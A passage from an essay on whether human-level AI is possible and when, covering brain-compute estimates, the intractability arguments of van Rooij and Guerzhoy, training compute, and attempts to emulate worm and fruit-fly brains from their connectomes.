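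They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding binary digits, that many programs could use. None is specialised for a game, though a careless researcher might have concluded from these results that one was specialised for Donkey Kong.

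Jonas and Kording also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel displayed. A few transistors seemed to respond strongly to brightness, as some neurons do, although they had no direct role in producing it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were only side effects of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, they did find signs of the chip's clock and of the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

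None of these results gave the explanation that engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. The researchers had complete information about the chip's implementation, but their methods did not reveal its algorithm. They acknowledged that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that tasks isolating a single operation would have made the removals more informative. Even so, the chip should have been much easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and they could measure or change any part of it.

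The wiring map did make an exact simulation possible, partly because engineers already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. This should encourage people who want to copy a brain, if they can learn as much about its neurons. It is less helpful for designing a new brain. A person with only the map could run the games but could not say how many transistors a simpler chip would need or how to arrange them.

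### Finding a design without understanding it

Supporters of the sufficiency claim can accept all of this and reply that nobody needs to understand a mind to produce one. Evolution produced human brains through a blind search of possible genomes, without a theory of intelligence. Training a network also searches possible weights for an organisation that nobody designed.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the recent history of AI in much the same way. Attempts to understand intelligence stagnated for years, then developers succeeded by "growing" systems they don't understand. It also notes that more or less the same genes that let people chip stone axes later let them build nuclear reactors. Human brains didn't need a new specialised area for each invention, which suggests that evolution found something general.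 A search that finds a general ability doesn't have to start again for every task.

Evolution is a very good reply to anyone who thinks Anderson's argument rules out human-level AI, because it shows that a search can find what nobody can derive. But evolution succeeded with a particular objective, in a particular world, over hundreds of millions of years, so developers can't assume that a different search will also succeed.

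A search needs an objective that leads to intelligence. Evolution favoured whatever survived and reproduced, and most species, including bacteria, have managed that without anything like human intelligence. A network may likewise do well on its training objective without acquiring every ability its developers hoped for.

The search also has to cover a set of designs that includes a good one, and then reach it. A single threshold unit can't learn XOR, for example, because no setting of its weights computes it. Ganguli gives a reason to be optimistic about reaching a good design, despite an earlier worry that training would get stuck at weights where every small change increases the error, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. If the error at a flat point were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, it would rise in all of ten directions only once in 1,024 cases. With a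 billion directions, this would practically never happen. Real networks aren't this random, but the calculation helps explain why training can usually reduce the error further. It doesn't show that a network with a very low error will be intelligent.

Finally, the search needs data, and human learning is a poor guide to how much. Ganguli estimates that developers train large language models on about ten trillion words, while a person encounters about a hundred million, or 100,000 times fewer. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a child also learns by seeing and acting, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. But nobody could have worked out from the number of neurons in a brain that the first networks to hold a good conversation would need so much text.

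### What emerges from training

The text also supplies much of the organisation that training produces. Partly for this reason, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". The researchers often mean a sudden gain on a benchmark, or an ability that nobody specifically trained the model to have. In the study of complex systems, according to Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires at least that a simpler description becomes possible, one that leaves out most of the detail and still predicts what the system will do. For example, someone studying water in a pipe can use its pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden or surprising.

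To show that an ability of a language model is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to look inside the network and find simplified quantities that explain the network's behaviour. One possible case is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study claimed that this representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network depends on the representation to choose legal moves.

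In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, similar parts produce a complex structure by following simple rules, as atoms do when they form a crystal. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training fits its weights to a vast amount of text already full of structure. If that text contains most of what the model learns, then training resembles programming, and it is misleading to say that intelligence emerges directly from a large enough network.

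Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. A physicist can use the inverse-square law, in which a force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, to understand both gravity and electric charge. They think intelligence means doing more with less, and that nobody has yet shown language models to have it. This is a reasonable use of the word, and similar to Chollet's. But if intelligence means competence, a machine that solved every problem wastefully would still be intelligent, and efficiency would matter mainly because it made the machine cheaper to run.

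### Whether the search is too expensive

Finding something can take far more work than using it. Someone who knows the combination to a lock with four dials can open it in a few seconds, but someone who doesn't may need 10,000 tries. With eight dials, opening the lock takes about twice as long, while finding the combination may take 100 million tries. A brain's operations per second correspond to the work of opening the lock, and training corresponds to the search for the combination. Training is much better than trying every combination, but we can't tell from the brain's speed how much training is enough.

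van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that the search is hopelessly expensive. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so a suitable program must exist. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

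Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all behaviours. If 3 out of 100 behaviours are humanlike in some situation, random choice succeeds 3% of the time, and the program must do better by a margin ε(n). The margin can shrink, but not too quickly, as the length n of the situation's description increases. This is a very low standard for humanlike behaviour, and Dr. Ingenia only needs a reasonable chance of meeting it.

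The proof connects her task to a problem that computer scientists already know is hard. Someone receives examples labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the program it produced. A program that clearly beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and failure would suggest that they weren't. So a fast method for her task would also solve the hard problem. This makes her task NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically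 unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a serious gap in this argument. The hard problem allows the examples to follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, but human behaviour follows much more specific patterns, as when a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strange patterns that make the problem hard. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently generated pattern, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s.

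Guerzhoy also observes that the same proof would apply to labeling the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Networks have learned to do this well. The proof would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones, which is easy to learn.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure in their heads, including cryptographic scrambling, whose results are extremely hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and would often need pen and paper. If the data included their written steps, the procedure might be much easier to learn.

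I think Guerzhoy's criticism is right. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, and nobody else has proved it either. Work on human reasoning gives another reason not to infer too much from the hardest cases. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, choosing a rational action is intractable in some cases, yet people usually choose well enough to get by. They may rarely meet the hardest cases, or they may settle for a decent choice, and a trained network could do the same.

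### What reduction does license

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) denies even that human-level AI is possible. It claims that building such a machine would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model, and that the argument from physical brains to equally capable computers "establishes nothing". The essay is right that brains being physical doesn't by itself show that a computer can do what they do, since the argument also needs premises 2 and 3. But a builder doesn't necessarily need an accurate model of the brain. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything, and chess programs beat world champions without simulating a champion's brain.

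If premises 1 to 3 are true, human-level machines are possible, and running one needs at most the computing power it takes to simulate a brain in enough detail. Van Roy makes a related point about systems built in levels in *Attack of the Glib Reductionists*. The lower level limits what the higher level can compute, but understanding the lower level doesn't reveal what the higher level will do, because that depends partly on historical accidents.

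The limit is loose, because nobody knows how much detail is enough, and a better design might need far less computing than a brain. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with a tiny fraction of the computing a person's brain uses to do the same. The limit also covers only the computing needed to run the machine, not to find its design. A forecaster could set a similar limit on finding the design by estimating the computing needed to simulate evolution, but would have to guess how much of the animals' bodies and surroundings to include.

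## How much computing does a brain do, and is the number a threshold?

To predict a date from the sufficiency claim, a forecaster needs a figure for N, the operations per second that human-level AI requires. Forecasters usually estimate N from how much computing a brain does. Published estimates range from about 10¹³ to 10⁴³ operations per second, mainly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain a computer would have to copy.

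### Scaling up the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, a piece of nerve tissue whose job engineers already knew how to do. The retina, at the back of the eye, picks out edges and movement and sends the results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Robot vision programs do something similar with video, so he used them to estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of nerve tissue.

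- The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles about ten images a second, which is 10⁷ detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

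The last step is the shakiest. Moravec uses "large" to mean volume, but he also puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, which is only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹².

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its specialised chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, which is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30. The two players would then have applied roughly equal computing power to the game, which would explain why they were so evenly matched.

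This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain did 10¹⁶ operations a second, the match would be just as consistent with an efficiency of about 1/3,000. Later chess programs also played as well with far less computing, so equal skill doesn't imply equal computing power.

### Counting signals between neurons

Bostrom reported Moravec's figure in 1998 but also made an estimate from the brain's parts. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information per signal:

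10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He counted each bit as an operation and wrote the total as 10¹⁷. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. The firing rate also looks too high. In a 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he and Anders Sandberg used one signal a second in a worked example of simulation costs. At that rate, his formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

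The two estimates from 1998 differ by a factor of a thousand because Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate the brain's neurons, while Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the same work without simulating them. Bostrom's 10¹⁷ operations a second comes to a million per neuron, and Moravec's 10¹⁴ comes to 1,000. Moravec admitted that 1,000 is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed very efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at once. A robot vision program, for example, finds edges without simulating any cell in the retina.

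This is Moravec's trade-off between computing power and insight, since a builder can use such shortcuts only after finding out what each group of neurons does. Bostrom expected that researchers who could connect simulated neurons correctly would find the shortcuts fairly soon. But he noted that they might first need a complete working brain to study, in which case the shortcuts would come too late to help build the first human-level AI. So N depends partly on what the builder knows, as Yudkowsky argued.

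### How much detail to copy

Kurzweil's figure falls between the other two. Grace (2015) quotes his belief that 10¹⁶ calculations a second will be enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence". The AI researcher Tim Dettmers objected that Kurzweil had simply multiplied neurons, synapses and firing rates. Neurons receive most of their signals on branches called dendrites, which process the signals before they reach the cell body. Dettmers thought this processing alone raised the estimate of the brain's computing by several orders of magnitude.

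Sandberg and Bostrom's report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives several estimates of the computing needed to copy a human brain, at different levels of detail. For each estimate, it projects a range of dates when a million dollars might buy that much computing. The earlier date assumes that the trend in supercomputer prices continues, and the later date uses the slower trend for ordinary computers.

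| What the computer simulates | Number of items | Operations per second | Projected date for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| Individual neurons that send pulses | 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Chemicals used in metabolism | 10¹⁸ quantities | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
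| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

They calculated each figure by multiplying the number of items by the operations per update and the updates per second. For groups of neurons, this is 10¹³ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁵. For individual neurons, the factors they list actually multiply to 10¹⁹. According to Grace, participants in their workshop considered 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ the most plausible levels. But these figures are for copying a brain, and a machine could be as competent as a brain without being a copy of one.

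In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing would be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks. After consulting more than 30 experts, he found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough with the right software, and less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's that scale up from one part of the brain, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.

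One of Carlsmith's methods uses physics to set an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each FLOP a computer would need to do the same work, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second is enough. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, but some of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in such arguments.

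He also noticed that some experts start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start with all the brain's complexity and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. Because so little is known about what most neural circuits do, an expert's starting point can largely determine the answer.

Work since then has not settled the matter. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit and says the question "has no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, but it assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest they physically could, which happens in no brain. AI Impacts estimated about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ from the rate at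 which the brain moves information around. That estimate assumes that brains have the same ratio of computing to communication as computers, an assumption the group had not investigated.

### One neuron and a thousand artificial ones

One way to test Dettmers's point about dendrites is to measure how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started with a detailed computer model of a rat's cortical pyramidal cell, a large neuron with many branches. They fed signals into the simulated cell's synapses and trained a network to predict its output to the millisecond, adding layers until the network was 99% accurate.

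Imitating a single biological neuron took an artificial network with five to eight layers and about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). A much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, needed only one artificial unit. Beniaguev and colleagues traced most of the difference to NMDA receptors, which respond to the voltage around them as well as to a chemical signal. These receptors let signals that arrive close together on a branch strengthen each other. When the researchers left the receptors out, one hidden layer was enough to imitate the cell, compared with the seven needed by the network in their 2019 preprint when the receptors were included.

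Human neurons may be even harder to predict. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size are less accurate at predicting models of human neurons than models of rat neurons.

So counting one artificial unit per neuron probably makes an artificial network look too brain-like. The result's implications for N are less clear. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million weights, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. If a computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight every millisecond, it needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for one neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is about 2 × 10²¹, or 20,000 times Bostrom's 10¹⁷.

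There are good reasons to think this is too high. Four layers already do nearly as well as seven. About three quarters of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are much smaller and simpler than pyramidal cells. The brain as a whole might also work without such exact timing. But the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine that the study only compares one model with another, so real neurons might be more complex.

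Imitating a part exactly can also take far more computing than doing its job. Simulating all 3,510 transistors of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied takes many operations for every addition the chip performs, but another computer can do the same addition in one instruction. A brain may likewise use only some of its neurons' abilities. *In the Spotlight*, published by Beniaguev's institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, leaves the question of which abilities the brain uses to future work.

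### What happened when computers passed the estimates

If one of these figures is a threshold, something dramatic should happen soon after computers reach it. In October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure, reaching 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Supercomputers have since passed several of the higher estimates.

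| Estimate | Operations per second | A supercomputer that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | K computer, 2011 |
| Bostrom, from synapses | 10¹⁷ | Summit, 2018 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | Frontier, 2022 |

Some estimates are in instructions and others are in FLOP. Grace converts Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, a small difference compared with the other differences here.

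Bostrom predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. They reached both speeds in those periods, so slow hardware progress doesn't explain why human-level AI did not appear on these machines.

A supporter could reply that nobody used these machines to try to build human-level AI. Moravec expected this in 1998, when he wrote that owners of supercomputers would keep them for scientific problems, and that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. This defence is fair for 2005 but much weaker for 2020. By then, as Carlsmith noted, a single V100 chip performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost around $10,000. AI companies owned many of them and still did not have human-level AI.

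Newer chips are faster. *The Role of High-Performance GPU Resources in Large Language Model Based Radiology* (2025) lists Nvidia's A100 at up to 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at low precision, and its successor, the H100, at roughly three times that. So one H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's best guess, and a hundred match Bostrom's 10¹⁷. Reaching 10²² would take about ten million H100s, more than anyone has put in one cluster.

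Researchers can run a network as large as a brain without a fast computer. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on just 27 processors, according to the report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, his program regenerated the connections as needed instead of storing them. A computer four million times faster would have run the same simulation in real time without making the network any better organised.

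Grace pointed out that if people were sure they had passed human-level hardware and nothing had happened, they could rule out hardware being overwhelmingly important. There is now good evidence against a threshold at 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ beyond which hardware alone would bring human-level AI within a few years. The evidence against a threshold at 10¹⁸ is weaker, because few AI developers could use that much computing power until recently, and there is none yet against one at 10²². Supporters of the threshold idea could keep defending it for decades by raising their estimate after each failed prediction, so it is testable only if they commit to a number in advance.

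### Memory and the movement of data

A machine that performs enough operations may still lack the memory to run a brain-sized network. Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴ bytes. AMD's MI250X, another AI chip, does about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, so a single chip exceeds his figure for speed. But it has only 128 gigabytes of memory, so storing all the synapses would take about 780 chips.

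The chips would also have to exchange data constantly, because neurons in one part of the brain send signals to many others. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memory and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing power does. In 1998 Bostrom had expected speed to be the bottleneck. Memory per chip has grown more slowly than operations per second, so a machine can pass an estimate of the brain's operations per second well before it could run the network.

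### How far a thousandfold error moves the date

A thousandfold error in N is about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If N is a thousand times larger than a forecaster thought, the hardware arrives about 10 years later than forecast if capacity doubles every 12 months, and about 15 years later if it doubles every 18. Supercomputers took 13 years to go from Moravec's estimate to Bostrom's, which is within that range.

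The full range of estimates is too wide for this to help much. There are 33 doublings between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁵, which would take 33 to 50 years at the same rates. In 2015 Grace calculated that human-level hardware cost between $3 and $1 trillion an hour, depending on the estimate, and placed its arrival "somewhere in a half-century long haze". Doublings may also take longer than Bostrom assumed. On the slowest trend in the report for the Future of Humanity Institute, computing per dollar takes 6.4 years to grow tenfold, so a thousandfold error shifts the date by about 19 years.

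### Running a mind and training one

These estimates are all for running a mind, and training one takes far more computing. Carlsmith cites a network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer just fast enough to classify one picture a second would have needed about 32 years to train the network.

The gap is larger for language models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the training compute of GPT-4 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A computer with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take more than 300 years to do that much work. Ten thousand such computers could do it in about 12 days if they lost no time to coordination. They could then run 10,000 copies of any system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

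This helps explain why nothing happened when computers passed the lower estimates. If a network has to learn, the hardware to run it becomes affordable long before the hardware to train it does. Moravec partly anticipated this in 1998, when he expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into each robot. But his figure of 10¹⁴ was for the robot's computer, so the training machine would need 10¹⁷, the same as Bostrom's estimate for simulating every neuron.

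The computing needed to train a network depends partly on the computing needed to run it, since training consists largely of running the network over and over. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, played about five million games against itself. A larger network therefore usually takes more computing to train, and Carlsmith made his estimate partly to help his colleague Ajeya Cotra work out training requirements. But the brain's speed doesn't show how much training a network will need, and *GATE* treats running and training as separate requirements. It sets the running requirement for the hardest tasks at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, roughly 30 times Carlsmith's figure, on the grounds that brains are unusually efficient. It allows for a hundredfold error in either direction.

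## Does copying a brain's wiring reproduce what it does?

Researchers can test premises 2 and 3 without relying on premise 4 by copying a brain. If a computer runs an accurate copy of an animal's neurons and the copy does what the animal does, that is good evidence that computation is what matters in a brain and that artificial units can perform it. Failure is harder to interpret, because a premise could be false or the copy could be missing something.

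Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might simulate the writer well. But if a friend mentioned a childhood holiday that isn't in the diary, the model would probably invent the details, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the memory or lack it. Because a simulation can be competent without sharing the brain's internal causes, only an emulation can show whether the copied wiring produces the competence.

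### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a map of its neurons and the connections between them, the first connectome. The map included about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The project took 15 years because the researchers had to trace each neuron with coloured pens through printed microscope images of very thin slices of the worm.

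Forty years later, nobody has a computer model that does everything the worm does. A living worm follows chemicals to food, moves to its preferred temperature and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. But in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the simulated neurons to the body, so the simulated worm can't react to what it meets.

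BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added the missing feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. When its developers removed the synapses or gap junctions, the simulated worm had trouble moving forward, so the connections contribute to the behaviour. But the developers set the properties of the synapses by adjusting them until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, not by taking them from the map.

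An ordinary home computer can simulate the worm's 302 neurons, but researchers lack the data they need. A wiring map shows where two neurons meet but not how strongly one affects the other, and it doesn't always show whether that effect is excitatory or inhibitory. It also leaves out chemicals that drift between neurons without crossing a synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that can carry such signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

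Anyone copying a worm's wiring also has to choose which worm to copy. White's team combined slices from several animals, and later maps show that 40 to 50% of the synapses can differ between two worms of the same age. These worms behave in broadly similar ways, so many of the exact connections may not matter much, but nobody knows which ones do.

### Stimulating the neurons one by one

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured some of what the wiring map leaves out. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when active. In 113 worms, they stimulated a different neuron every 30 seconds and watched how the others in the head responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably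 changed the activity of the other. Their statistical test was strict, so the true number is probably higher.

They then compared these responses with the wiring, using a computer model that followed signals along every route between two neurons. Counting only the synapses that directly connect the two would miss the effect of indirect routes. For example, if neuron A excites C but also excites B, which inhibits C, then C may not respond at all. The researchers based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and estimated from the neurons' genes whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

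Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to have larger measured responses, but across all pairs the predictions fit the measurements poorly. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time, was below 0. The researchers then had a computer find the connection strengths and signs that best fit the measurements, without adding new connections. The fit improved but remained poor.

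Part of the explanation was that neurons also signal outside synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift to other neurons. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. Based on the wiring, three types of neuron should not have responded to RID, but they responded strongly in ordinary worms. In mutant worms with a defect in releasing these chemicals, the same neurons responded weakly or not at all. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that appeared to communicate only this way, sometimes in under a second.

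Randi and colleagues had to hold the worms still, and their engineered strain was much less active than normal worms. Their model also relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the model, since many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response. The measured responses also predicted the neurons' activity without stimulation better than the wiring did.

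This is strong evidence that the worm's wiring map does not fully describe its computation. It is not evidence against premise 3, because a program can include drifting chemicals once somebody has measured their effects. These chemicals may also matter less for fast signalling in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

Some newer models still leave out signalling outside synapses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which studies how groups of neurons become active together, acknowledges this omission in its simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* repeats the atlas's experiment in software, stimulating a core set of simulated neurons one at a time, and finds that this core favours forward movement.

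Other researchers have tried to do without biological detail. Simeon and colleagues, whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The networks succeeded for up to about 20 seconds. Reaching about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be a simulation, because its design doesn't have to match the worm's wiring.

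### What the fly's wiring predicted

The fruit fly has given better results. Researchers finished the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain in 2024, and *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) used it to simulate more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

The fly model's simulated neurons are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which are simple but, unlike the units in most artificial networks, send brief pulses over time. Incoming signals raise or lower a unit's voltage, which constantly leaks back towards its resting level, and the unit fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and half of the voltage leaks away at each step. If a unit receives 6 at every step, its voltage goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, so it fires on the third step. If it receives 4, its voltage goes from 4 to 6 to 7 and stays below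 8, so it never fires. In the model, the number of synapses between two neurons determines how strongly one affects the other, and the chemical a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits.

The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at which others fired. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the brain's feeding region would activate motor neurons, and the researchers confirmed this by using light to stimulate those neurons in real flies. When they activated the model's neurons that sense touch on the antennae, the model identified a small circuit that real flies use to groom their antennae.

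Reports give the model's overall accuracy as either 91% or 95%. Both figures refer to predictions about particular circuits, so they don't mean that the model reproduces over 90% of what a fly does. The model had no body, did not learn, treated all neurons as having the same electrical properties, and left out chemicals that drift between neurons.

One likely reason the crude fly model worked, when the worm's wiring predicted so little, is that the fly researchers asked an easier question. They mostly tested which neurons respond in circuits close to the senses or muscles, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of every response across the worm's head. Fly neurons also rely more on pulses than worm neurons do, which suits a model whose units fire.

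*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to deal with missing data. The researchers built a network with the measured connections of 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They did not know how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are, so they set these values by training the network to detect movement in videos. They never trained it on recordings from neurons, but its activity agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies of real fly neurons.

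This result supports premises 2 and 3 well, because a network with the fly's wiring, trained on the fly's task, worked much like the fly's own neurons. It also gives some support to the idea that training can supply what a builder doesn't know. But Lappalainen and colleagues started with wiring that had already evolved, and they had to know what the circuit was for. Nobody can specify a task like "detect movement" for every part of a human brain. The study also did not try to model the rest of the fly's brain or its behaviour.

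### Claims of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a copy of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the copy covered over 125,000 neurons and that the body ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The announcement, which Human Progress reprinted as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, said the brain's own circuits drove several different behaviours. Eon had built on Shiu and colleagues' model and an existing simulation of the fly's body.

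Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a copied brain would control a body. One reason for caution is that the connectome Eon used covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which contains the neurons that move a fly's legs. Something other than the copied wiring therefore has to turn the brain's signals into leg movements.

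Realistic movement alone is weak evidence that copying a brain's wiring reproduces what it does. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network. Its developers trained the network to imitate recordings of real flies and did not copy a fly's brain.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd model by connecting the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They wired the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched recordings of real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and the researchers left the worm's wiring unchanged. They concluded that the trained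 network did all the learning, and that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's.

*The digital sphinx* did not test a random network. One reviewer, in comments published with the paper, asked for that test or one with the worm's connections shuffled. Another pointed out that worms wriggle and flies walk rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm. The experiment also doesn't directly test Eon's model, which Eon said did not rely on this kind of training. The first reviewer complained that Eon had released no scientific paper or code with its claims, which left outsiders with little to test.

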